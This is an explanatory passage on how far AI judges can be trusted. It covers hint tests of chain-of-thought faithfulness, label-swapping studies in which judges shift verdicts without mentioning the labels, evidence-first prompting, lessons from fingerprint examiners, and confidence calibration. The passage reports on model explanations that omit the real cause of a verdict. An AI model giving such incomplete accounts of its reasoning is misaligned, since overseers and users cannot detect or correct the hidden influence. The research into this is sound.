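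Readers also can't easily tell from the text which parts of the reasoning matter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a tool that splits a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning, in cases where both answers were the same. The two sets overlapped considerably. Removing the shared features usually made the answer less likely, but the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of this effect. Cases with above-median overlap had a 54 percent chance of an above-median effect, compared with 50 percent if the two measures were unrelated. In a case study, some concepts that influenced the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

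### Do hint tests exaggerate the problem?

Every explanation leaves something out. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. They ran the usual test on three small models, using three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. By the usual standard, at least 80 percent of the reasoning was unfaithful. They then looked for signs that this reasoning still reflected how the models had reached their answers.

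They first asked whether the models would mention the hint if given more attempts. For each question, they generated 128 responses. If n of these switched to the hinted answer and c of those n mentioned the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With 16 attempts and the professor's opinion as the hint, Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9. The two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and the black squares, extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the steep rise for the professor hint to mean that a model can report the hint but often leaves it out.

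However, a score can be high after 16 attempts even if few responses mention the hint. If each response had a 13 percent chance of mentioning it, 16 responses would include at least one mention about 90 percent of the time. Most users of an AI judge read only one response, and they would see no mention of the hint about seven times in eight.

Their second argument is stronger. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that didn't mention the hint, and gave it back to the model with the hint removed from the question. They then measured how likely the model was to choose the hinted answer. The hint's effect has two parts:

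effect through the reasoning = P(question without hint, reasoning written with hint) − P(question without hint, original reasoning)

direct effect = P(question with hint, original reasoning) − P(question without hint, original reasoning)

where P is the probability of the hinted answer. With the professor hint, the effect through the reasoning was above zero for all three models on every task. So the reasoning did help produce the answer, although it omitted the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when the metadata gave the answer away, and the effect through the reasoning was generally larger with the black squares.

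A judge could work the same way. If it sees a label attributing the seven-step proof to a weak model, it may read the steps more harshly, find the gap in step 7 and reject the proof because of it. The gap then contributed to the rejection, but the judge might never have looked for it without the label.

Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the AI judge they used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31 percent of the real mentions, and that only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real. For part of their evidence, they reran the tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions didn't change.

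Barez and colleagues reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous, even if hint tests overstate it. They agree that an explanation needn't describe every internal computation, but they say it must include every cause that was important to the answer. A hint that changes the answer is clearly important, so reasoning that omits it fails their standard, however much the stated reasons contributed to the answer.

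The two sides disagree mostly about how much an explanation may leave out before it stops being faithful. Whether or not the explanation counts as faithful, the omission harms people relying on an AI judge, because they can't discount the influence of a label that the reasons never mention. But the objection does show that leaving out a cue doesn't make the stated reasons irrelevant. They may have helped produce the verdict, and they are still worth checking.

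Hint tests are also narrow, because the researchers choose both the cause and the effect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behavior that nobody had planted in *Would This Change Your Answer?* In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code in which randomNum(10, 2) picks a whole number from 2 to 11. The model said the range was 2 to 9, and it made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had apparently misled the model, because the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" without changing what the code did.

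An AI investigator found this by changing one detail at a time and rerunning the model, at a cost of about one or two dollars per investigation. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the same process on reasoning models, it found many behaviors whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought. They also warn that success in hint tests may not carry over, citing a method that gained 35 percentage points in a hint test but only 2 on a more general set of questions. The rates from hint tests therefore don't measure how often a judge omits the real cause of its verdict in ordinary use. Changing a suspect detail and asking the judge again can at least show whether that detail matters.

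### Swapping the labels on an answer

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) applied this method to AI judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They used 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added a made-up label for each text, such as a writing date of 2025 for the first and 1950 for the second. They then swapped the labels and asked the judge to choose again. The texts stayed the same, so a judge that ignored the labels would choose the same text both times.

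The researchers tested six judges and six kinds of label: the date, the source (a human, an expert, an AI model or unknown), and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each judge gave its choice and a brief explanation.

The verdict shift rate shows how far the labels moved the verdicts. The text of the paper defines it as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but its tables report a net difference:

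verdict shift rate = (share of pairs in which the judge chose the first text when it had label A) − (share in which it chose the first text when it had label B)

The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of the judge's explanations that mention the label.

On the factual answers, GPT-4o's verdict shift rate for dates was 30 percent. The rate would be 30 percent if, for example, it chose the first answer in 65 of 100 pairs when the date label was 2025 and in 35 when the label was 1950. None of its explanations mentioned the date, so its cue acknowledgment rate was 0.

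Swapping the dates changed at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts. The number could be higher because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the net shift. If 35 verdicts moved toward the newer label and 5 moved toward the older one, for example, the shift would be 30 points, but 40 verdicts would have changed. For the same reason, a label may have affected verdicts even when the shift is near zero.

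The effects were often larger for stories. This table gives the shift toward the named label, with the acknowledgment rate in brackets:

| Judge | Newer over older | Human over AI | Educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% (0%) | 16% (0%) | 8% (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% (1%) | 7% (0%) | 19% (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31% (0%) | 45% (1.5%) | 35% (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29% (5%) | 25% (0%) | 74% (13%) |
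| Claude 3 Haiku | 71% (0%) | 25% (0%) | 65% (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14% (0%) | 11% (0%) | 46% (5.5%) |

Each figure comes from only 100 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little, but chance can't explain shifts of 65 or 74 points. Averaged over all judges and labels, the shift was about 23 percent for stories, where judges mentioned the labels in 2 percent of their explanations, and about 18 percent for factual answers, where they mentioned them in 10 percent. Gender had little net effect, with shifts between −6 and 4 percent, and no judge mentioned it.

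Judges also mentioned labels that didn't seem to affect their verdicts. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen3 235B mentioned them in 46 percent of its explanations for factual answers, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. When the labels gave dates, it mentioned them in 57 percent of its explanations, and its verdicts still shifted by 32 points. So mentioning a cue doesn't show that the cue decided the verdict, and it doesn't prevent the cue from influencing the judge.

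Some of the labels might be reasonable evidence. A 1950 explanation of a scientific question could be out of date, and an expert is more likely than a stranger to be right. Preferring a story because of its date is harder to defend. A judge that used a label as evidence could have cited it in its reasons, but GPT-4o shifted by 18 points toward factual answers labeled as an expert's, compared with answers from an unknown source, and never mentioned the label.

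The wording of the instructions probably lowered the acknowledgment rates. Marioriyad and colleagues asked each judge to explain why its chosen text was better, not what had influenced the choice, and the reply format put the choice before the explanation. A judge could follow those instructions by discussing only the text. But many people who use AI judges ask for reasons similarly, so the reasons they get would also leave out what influenced the choice.

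### Fixing the evidence before the preference

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied how labels affect both the verdict and the explanation, and tested a remedy. Their judges compared two summaries of the same document under five conditions:

- **Blind:** the judge sees no labels.
- **Truth:** labels say whether a language model or an older extractive program, which copies sentences from the document, wrote each summary.
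- **Flip:** the two labels are the wrong way round.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry badges that look credible but say nothing about quality.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides with the flipped labels, then sees the true ones and decides again.

Real differences in quality could hide the effect of a label, so in most tests a single language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other. This made the "true" labels on these pairs arbitrary, and the best verdict was usually a tie.

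The researchers also compared explanations from the Blind and Flip conditions in cases where the verdict was the same. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distance between the two:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The paper reports values of about 0.75 to 0.81 and concludes that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. These values are unlikely under the formula. Two unrelated texts would score about 0.5, and a score of 0.75 would require a cosine similarity of −0.5. The two explanations would have to be less alike than unrelated texts, even though both discuss the same summaries. The values would make more sense as another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that change by more than a set amount.

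A separate measure, which is easier to interpret, is whether an explanation's wording is closer to what the label would suggest about the summary or to the opposite. When the verdict didn't change, Mistral 7B scored about 0.43 and Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.25 and 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three judges scored about 0.10 or less. So a label can affect a judge's reasons without changing its verdict, but the effect was pronounced in only two of the five judges.

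The remedy, called Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge commit to its evidence before it states a preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support each note. It gives no verdict yet.
2. The notes are now final, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using nothing else.
3. The combined scores determine the verdict, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

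Tapwal and colleagues compared this with asking for a verdict directly and with telling the judge to consider the same four criteria before deciding. The table shows how often each judge in the Reveal-After condition changed its verdict after seeing the true labels.

| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
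| Mistral 7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

Proof-Before-Preference reduced the share of verdicts that judges revised from 75–85 percent to 5–22 percent. Having judges consider the criteria first made almost no difference, so the improvement seems to come from making them commit to quoted evidence. Ties may account for part of the drop, since a judge that sees no difference has little to revise. With no labels, judges using Proof-Before-Preference called 82 to 94 percent of the near-equal pairs ties, while judges asked for a direct verdict almost never did. But ties can't explain the whole drop, because judges that considered the criteria first also called 71 to 84 percent of the pairs ties and still revised their verdicts about as often as before.

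It is less certain that the labels caused the revisions. None of the five conditions has the judge decide again with the same labels, so some judges may have changed their verdicts just because they were asked again. It is also puzzling that when judges gave direct verdicts, the true labels moved them toward the summary the labels favored, but the flipped labels hardly did. A judge that simply followed labels would have moved toward the favored summary in both cases.

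Both label-swapping studies used older or small models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku are well behind current judges, and all five of Tapwal and colleagues' judges have only seven to nine billion parameters. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and didn't repeat the tests with different random seeds. The fall in revisions is large and appears in all five judges, so the method is worth trying on newer ones, but the exact percentages may not carry over.

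The researchers' instructions for Proof-Before-Preference let the judge see the labels while it writes its notes, so the labels can still affect which passages it quotes. Removing irrelevant labels is simpler and safer, just as it is easier to keep irrelevant case details from a human expert than to ask the expert to ignore them.

Some cues, such as length or a confident tone, are part of the work and can't be removed. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with repetition. When judges gave a verdict directly, their choices shifted toward the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points. When they considered the criteria first, the shift grew to between 9 and 14 points. With Proof-Before-Preference, it was at most 2 points. Rewriting a summary in a more assertive tone gave nearly the same results. The researchers suggest that criteria such as fluency gave the judges a legitimate-sounding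 reason to reward the tone.

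## What studies of forensic examiners show

Background information can sway human experts too, and forensic laboratories faced this problem long before anyone used AI judges. Like AI judges, fingerprint examiners give a verdict and point to features that support it, and they have traditionally expressed great confidence. Researchers have tested them on thousands of comparisons with known answers, and in some tests they also recorded which features each examiner relied on.

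### How a fingerprint examiner works

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes the usual method, which has four steps:

1. In the analysis, the examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and decides whether it shows enough reliable detail to be worth comparing.
2. In the comparison, the examiner places it beside a print from a known person and looks for features that agree or differ. The most important features are the places where a ridge ends or splits in two.
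3. In the evaluation, the examiner concludes that both prints came from the same finger (an identification), that they came from different fingers (an exclusion), or that the evidence is inconclusive.
4. In the verification, a second examiner repeats the first three steps. The FBI requires this for every identification but not for other conclusions.

The FBI sets no minimum number of matching features for identifying a fingerprint. Examiners decide how many are enough, and they need fewer when the print is clear. Examiners used to describe their identifications as 100 percent certain, so their stated confidence couldn't distinguish strong identifications from weak ones. Until 2010, an examiner who called a match only probable risked a review by the association that certifies examiners. FBI examiners no longer claim to be 100 percent certain.

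### Reasoning backward in the Brandon Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help. An FBI examiner marked seven features in the print and ran a computer search of the bureau's records, which returned 20 candidates. One was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed.

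The Spanish police did their own comparison of the prints and reported a negative result, but the FBI arrested Mayfield anyway. A court-appointed independent expert agreed with the FBI. On the same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification after Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, examined the error. The investigators had Daoud's fingerprints, so they could check the examiner's reasons as well as the verdict. As many as ten features of Mayfield's print did roughly resemble features of Daoud's, an unusual coincidence. But the examiner eventually listed 15 matching features, and five of the features used to identify Mayfield did not exist on Daoud's finger. At those places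 the crime-scene print was blurred or ambiguous, and the examiner had used Mayfield's print to interpret it.

The examiner had also changed the type or position of five of the seven features marked before the search. Each change made the crime-scene print look more like Mayfield's, and four of the five original readings had been right. The examiner told the investigators that ignoring the original markings during a comparison was normal practice.

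The FBI's experts also relied on very fine details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges. They counted the details that fitted Mayfield and attributed the rest to distortion. When the Spanish police disagreed, the examiner responded by expanding the list of fine details from five to seven, none of which matched Daoud's finger. The unit chief had found one pair of dots very persuasive, but the dots were missing from most of the FBI's other prints of Mayfield's finger.

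### Features marked after seeing the suspect's print

One case can't show how often examiners reason backward. In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014), 170 examiners each received 22 pairs of prints. For each pair, they first saw only the crime-scene print and marked the features they saw in it. The software then showed them the second print and recorded every change they made to their markings.

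| True source and conclusion | Comparisons with features added or deleted | Features added, as a share of those first marked |
|---|---|---|
| Same finger, identification | 90.3% | 21.1% |
| Same finger, inconclusive | 55.8% | 14.4% |
| Same finger, exclusion (wrong) | 40.8% | 8.5% |
| Different fingers, inconclusive | 23.3% | 5.1% |
| Different fingers, exclusion | 28.1% | 4.6% |

Revising the markings is therefore normal, even when the identification is right. Some practitioners defend going back and forth between the prints, and the study partly supports them. A panel of examiners reviewed a small sample of the changes and found most of them reasonable. In many cases, the examiner had probably noticed a detail in the first step but thought it too unclear to mark until the second print made it clear. Occasionally, though, an examiner marked a feature that nobody could have detected without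 the second print.

The panel's approval is only partly reassuring, because backward reasoning can produce sound reasons. If both prints come from the same finger, a feature that the examiner copies from the second print will usually be real. If the prints come from different fingers, copying leads the examiner to mark features that aren't there, as happened with Mayfield. Features marked late are therefore weaker evidence than features marked early, even when they turn out to be correct.

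Some identifications depended heavily on features that the examiner added after seeing the second print. In 140 cases, the examiner identified a print from eight or fewer matching features. In 93 of these, the examiner had added at least one of the features at that later stage.

The study's only false match also involved its most extreme revision of marked features. The examiner first marked 17 features, then deleted 16, moved the other and added 13. Ten other examiners compared the same prints; eight ruled out a match and two found the comparison inconclusive. The examiner who made the error had discarded every original feature in 16 of 22 comparisons. Such heavy revision looks like a warning sign, but one error isn't enough to tell how reliable a sign it is.

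### The same conclusion for different reasons

Many in the profession have assumed that it doesn't matter which features examiners use, as long as they reach the same conclusion. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2016), in *Interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints*, used the same test to see how much the features differ between examiners.

The researchers looked at cases in which two examiners both made an identification. When one examiner marked a feature as matching, the other also marked it 76 percent of the time in clear parts of the print and 57 percent of the time in unclear parts. Only one of the 1,696 identifications in the test was false, so nearly all of these examiners had reached the same right verdict while giving partly different reasons for it.

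Two examiners can give different features as their reasons and both be right, because a good print has more features than an identification needs. Some of the variation also comes from how examiners record their work. The profession has no detailed standard for marking features, and the test used procedures that many of the examiners didn't know. Researchers also have no correct list of features for a print, so they can only compare examiners with one another.

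Given these results, it is less surprising that Wang and colleagues found low rationale consistency in AI judges. Even trained examiners who agree on an identification each omit about a quarter of the features the other marked in clear areas of the print, and fingerprint features are more definite than the strengths and weaknesses of a chatbot's answer.

The examiners agreed much less about their reasons for exclusions. They were supposed to mark any discrepancy that supported an exclusion, but did so in only 29 percent of cases. When they did mark one, other examiners marked the same discrepancy barely more often than chance. In 11 percent of cases, other examiners had marked the discrepancy as a match. Ulery and colleagues suggest that examiners often notice a difference in the overall flow of the ridges that they can't locate at a single point.

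The exclusions were still informative, even though other examiners could rarely confirm the specific reasons for them. Pairs from different fingers made up about 20 percent of all comparisons in the test (578 of 2,957), but about 77 percent of the pairs that examiners excluded (427 of 557). Experts can evidently notice a real difference but be wrong about where it is, just as an AI judge might react to the gap in step 7 of the invented proof but blame step 4. Telling such an expert from one who is guessing requires a test with known answers.

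### Changing the story behind a print

In the Mayfield case, the suspect's print influenced how the examiner read the evidence. Information from outside the two prints can also affect the verdict. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) tested this on five experts averaging 17 years' experience.

For each of the five experts, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had called a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experienced examiners who knew nothing about the cases confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each expert the old pair, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for an opinion. The experts had agreed months earlier to be tested at some unannounced time, so they believed this was ordinary work. They were instructed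 to ignore the background and consider only the prints.

Four of the five changed their conclusion. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. The fifth stood by the original identification.

The study had no control group of experts who re-examined their old cases without the story, and examiners sometimes change their minds anyway. A later study gives a rough baseline. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), 72 examiners unknowingly repeated comparisons they had made seven months earlier, without any misleading background. They repeated 89.1 percent of their identifications. If each expert in the earlier study had an 11 percent chance of changing an identification, the chance that at least four of the five would do so is

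5 × 0.11⁴ × 0.89 + 0.11⁵ ≈ 0.0007

or less than one in a thousand. Five years is longer than seven months, so the true baseline may be higher. But it would have to be far higher to explain the result, especially since most changed decisions in the later study became inconclusive and didn't reverse completely.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. With only five people, the 95 percent interval for the share who change their verdict runs from about 28 to 99 percent. Dror and colleagues reply that if they had tested ten times as many experts and nobody else had changed, roughly a tenth would still have been susceptible. The story was also unusually strong, because an expert who hears that a pair is a famous mistake has a good reason to doubt that it matches, though the task was to judge the prints alone. The study tested only whether a story could push experts away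 from a match, so it doesn't show that one could push them into a false match.

Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) used more participants and a more routine kind of context in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*. They gave 43 experts the same six comparisons. Sixteen saw conclusions that supposedly came from an internationally recognized examiner, along with an official report. Twelve saw conclusions from an ordinary trained examiner, and 15 saw only the prints. The researchers also divided 86 medical students with no fingerprint training into three similar groups.

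Context affected both the experts and the students, but it affected the students more. The experts made 4 errors and the students made 46. There were twice as many students, so they made nearly six times as many errors per person. The context also made the experts more reluctant to declare an identification.

The two studies are fairly consistent, since the experts in both moved away from identifications. Training seems to protect against errors in ordinary verification, but context can still influence trained examiners. Neither study shows much about the effect of pressure in a terrorism investigation, where context may favor a match.

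### How often examiners are wrong

Bias matters less if examiners rarely make mistakes. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) measured how often they do in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, giving 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The pairs were difficult, and those from different fingers came from computer searches of more than 58 million people's records. These searches return the most similar prints, as the search in the Mayfield case did.

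The examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of about 0.1 percent. They wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of the pairs that came from the same finger. The rates differ partly because examiners regard a false match as the more serious error. They could also decline to decide, and they judged the crime-scene print unusable in 23 percent of all cases and called many other comparisons inconclusive.

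Examiners didn't always know when they were likely to be wrong. In the test, 85 percent of them made at least one false exclusion, though 65 percent had said they weren't aware of ever having made one since their training. They rated 13 of 450 false exclusions as very easy or obvious. But their difficulty ratings were generally a good guide to whether an exclusion was right.

A second fingerprint examiner usually reaches the same conclusion as the first. *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues, 2020) reports that a second examiner reproduced 87 percent of correct identifications and 80 percent of correct exclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a print had enough detail to support a conclusion, and examiners used different thresholds for this.

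Complete agreement within a small group can be misleading. Hicklin and colleagues took seven pairs on which 9 to 15 examiners had all agreed. When they gave each pair to at least 25 more examiners, agreement was no longer unanimous on any of the seven.

Practitioners and critics both point to limits in these tests. The examiners knew they were taking part in a study and might have been unusually careful, but they also worked without the discussions, reviews and verification that a laboratory would add. Rates also differed greatly between examiners, so the overall rates don't describe any particular examiner.

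### Blind verification and recording the evidence first

A second examiner, a unit chief and a court-appointed expert all confirmed the Mayfield identification. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, some of the outside experts who reviewed the case thought that knowing the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the verification. After the case, the FBI introduced blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded, for the comparisons with the greatest risk of error. In 2011, the FBI's standard procedure was still to give the verifying examiner the first examiner's notes and conclusion.

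We can estimate how well this would work from the 2011 accuracy study, whose examiners judged the same pairs without seeing one another's conclusions. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second blind examiner should have caught all six.

False exclusions are harder to catch. Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3 percent of all same-finger pairs in the test, a lower figure than 7.5 percent because it includes cases in which they judged the print unusable. If their errors were independent, two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair

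0.053 × 0.053 ≈ 0.3 percent

of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimate that the real figure is 0.85 percent, nearly three times as high, because distorted prints mislead many examiners in the same way. A second examiner would therefore repeat about 0.85/5.3, or 16 percent, of the first one's false exclusions and avoid the other 84 percent.

Asking the same examiner again helps less than asking a different one. When retested after seven months, examiners repeated 30 percent of their false exclusions. They didn't repeat any false matches, but the retest included only four.

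These estimates come from separate decisions, not from a trial of blind verification in working laboratories. The National Institute of Justice's *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?* describes a study by the Miami-Dade police in which independently verified decisions included no false matches and 3 percent false exclusions. This is encouraging, but the figures don't show how much of the accuracy came from verification. Blind verification also requires a second full examination. To hide the first verdict, a laboratory has to send exclusions and inconclusive results for verification too, because otherwise the second examiner knows that every case is an identification.

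A second remedy is to make examiners record what they see in the crime-scene print before they look at the suspect's. This is part of a wider approach called sequential unmasking, in which examiners receive case information in stages, only when they need it. The FBI Laboratory now requires examiners to complete and document their analysis of the crime-scene print before they see the suspect's.

The evidence for recording features first is more indirect. The software in the 2014 study enforced this rule, and examiners still changed their markings in 90 percent of identifications. The rule lets a reviewer see which features were added late, though it doesn't stop backward reasoning. In the false match, a reviewer could have seen at once that 13 of the 14 features marked at the end were new. None of these studies compares error rates with and without the rule, so how many mistakes it prevents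 can't be determined from them.

### How well the comparison fits AI judges

AI judges are easier to test than people. To test five experts, Dror and colleagues had to obtain consent months in advance, disguise the test as ordinary work and use cases from five years earlier. A model can judge the same work twice with no memory of the first attempt, so a developer can change a label, as Marioriyad and colleagues did, and repeat the test on as many cases as the budget allows.

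The same advantage applies to error rates. Each examiner in the accuracy study compared an average of only 33 pairs from different fingers. Suppose one of them made no false matches. The highest true error rate p that would still give such a clean record 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)³³ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.087. The examiner's true rate could therefore be almost 9 percent. If an AI judge made no false acceptances on 3,000 pieces of bad work, the same calculation would put the limit at 0.1 percent. That limit would apply only to work like the work in the test.

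Researchers can also learn more about an AI judge's reasons than about a forensic examiner's. Li and colleagues could plant an error in an answer and check whether the judge named it, whereas nobody can say exactly which features an examiner should have marked.

The forensic remedies are easy to enforce with software. An AI judge that grades an answer against a reference solution might see the solution in a vague answer, as the FBI examiner saw features of Mayfield's print in a blurred one. A developer could have the judge record the answer's claims before it receives the solution. Proof-Before-Preference applies a similar rule. The developer could also hide the first judge's verdict from a second judge.

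The examiners' low error rates don't apply to AI judges. Examiners spend years learning one narrow task, and they can decline to give a verdict when a print is poor. Many AI judges have to choose between two outputs even when they can't tell which is better. An AI judge that could answer "inconclusive" might make fewer errors, but it would leave more work for someone else.

Blind verification transfers to AI judges less well than the other remedies. It works because different examiners tend to make different mistakes, although even they made the same false exclusions more often than chance would predict. Two copies of one model share the same training and weaknesses, so hiding the first verdict from the second copy doesn't make its judgment independent. Running a judge twice is more like retesting the same examiner, and a model that runs with little randomness may repeat nearly all of its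 mistakes.

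## Whether a judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones

An AI judge can give a different confidence figure for each verdict, unlike the fingerprint examiners who called every identification 100 percent certain. If the figure were lower whenever the verdict was likely to be wrong, a developer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to a person or a stronger judge.

### Where the figure comes from

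The simplest way to measure a judge's confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100 with its verdict, which is called its stated confidence. Before the judge writes "A" or "B", it also computes a probability for each, and the probability of the one it writes is called the token probability. A developer can also run the judge several times with some randomness and count how often it reaches the same verdict, so nine rejections in ten runs give 90 percent. Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small formula that estimates from the judge's activations how likely the verdict is to be right.

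Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model's token probabilities can be reliable when its stated confidence isn't, or the other way round. They distinguish both from tone, such as hedging. "This proof is clearly invalid" sounds certain, but it contains no number to compare with a success rate, and a judge could write it while stating 60 percent confidence.

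Some measures of a judge's confidence are hard to get. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that Anthropic didn't provide token probabilities for any Claude model as of March 2026, and that OpenAI hid them whenever its reasoning models reasoned before answering. A probe needs the judge's activations, which companies don't usually share.

### Calibration and sorting

A judge is calibrated if, among the verdicts it gives with a certain confidence, the share that are right equals that confidence. To measure how far a judge falls short, researchers group verdicts with similar confidence, often in bands 10 points wide, and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

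expected calibration error = (n_1/N) × |a_1 − c_1| + … + (n_M/N) × |a_M − c_M|

where N is the number of verdicts, M is the number of groups, n_m is the number of verdicts in group m, a_m is the share of them that are right, and c_m is their average confidence. The Brier score instead compares each verdict's confidence with its outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × [(p_1 − y_1)² + … + (p_N − y_N)²]

where p_i is the confidence in verdict i, and y_i is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

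Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 95 percent confidence and 80 of them are right. All the verdicts fall into one group, so the calibration error is |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. The Brier score is

(80 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.95²) / 100 = 0.1825

A judge that was really right 95 percent of the time would do this badly by chance less than once in a million tries.

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 verdicts right. If it states 80 percent confidence every time, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the 20 wrong verdicts because it is the same for all 100. If it instead states 99 percent for the right verdicts and 90 percent for the wrong ones, it is badly overconfident when it is wrong, but anyone who accepts only the 99 percent verdicts avoids all 20 mistakes.

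The usual measure of how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Confidence stated by a judge that is right 80 times in 100 | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
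|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 15 points | 0.183 | 0.5 |
| 80% every time | 0 points | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| 99% when right, 90% when wrong | 18.8 points | 0.162 | 1 |

The last two judges have almost the same Brier score, even though one judge's confidence doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones at all and the other's separates them perfectly. The Brier score combines this separation with calibration, so it can't show which of the two a judge lacks.

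Real judges can also get better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones while their confidence matches their accuracy less well. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. They asked it to choose the best of four answers, which they showed it in four different orders. Averaging the four results raised its AUROC from 0.815 to 0.854 and its calibration error from 4.6 to 10.6 points.

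### Overconfidence on hard comparisons

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The researchers measured stated confidence, agreement over ten runs and, for eight of the judges, token probability. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy taken from the test of stated confidence.

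| Judge | Verdicts right | Error of stated confidence | Error of agreement over ten runs | Error of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 77.4% | 11.8 points | 13.0 points | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 points | 7.2 points | 6.8 points |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 points | 18.5 points | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 points | 34.5 points | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 points | 34.9 points | 34.5 points |
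| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 points | 47.1 points | 45.1 points |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 points | 68.9 points | 64.6 points |

Agreement across repeated runs was often the worst guide to whether a verdict was right. Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong about 36 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 34.5 points, which implies that its ten runs agreed almost completely whether it was right or wrong.

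Four of the 14 judges, including Mistral Nemo, scored well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The paper doesn't explain why, and part of their apparent overconfidence may come from how the study scored them.

An overconfident judge could still be useful if its most confident verdicts were reliable. Tian and colleagues looked at verdicts with a stated confidence within 10 points of either end of the scale. Nearly all of these were probably at the top, since a judge choosing between two answers has little reason to state a confidence below 10 percent. GPT-4.1 gave 38 percent of its verdicts in this range, and 83 percent of them were right, compared with 63 percent of its verdicts overall, so its confidence was informative even though it was too high. Llama 3.3 70B gave 43 percent of its verdicts in this range, but only 54 percent of them were right. Within 5 points of either end,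 Llama was right 52 percent of the time, little better than chance.

JudgeBench is deliberately hard, which makes overconfidence more likely. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of language models answering questions, found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A judge's calibration error is therefore specific to the kind of work on which it was measured.

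### Newer judges

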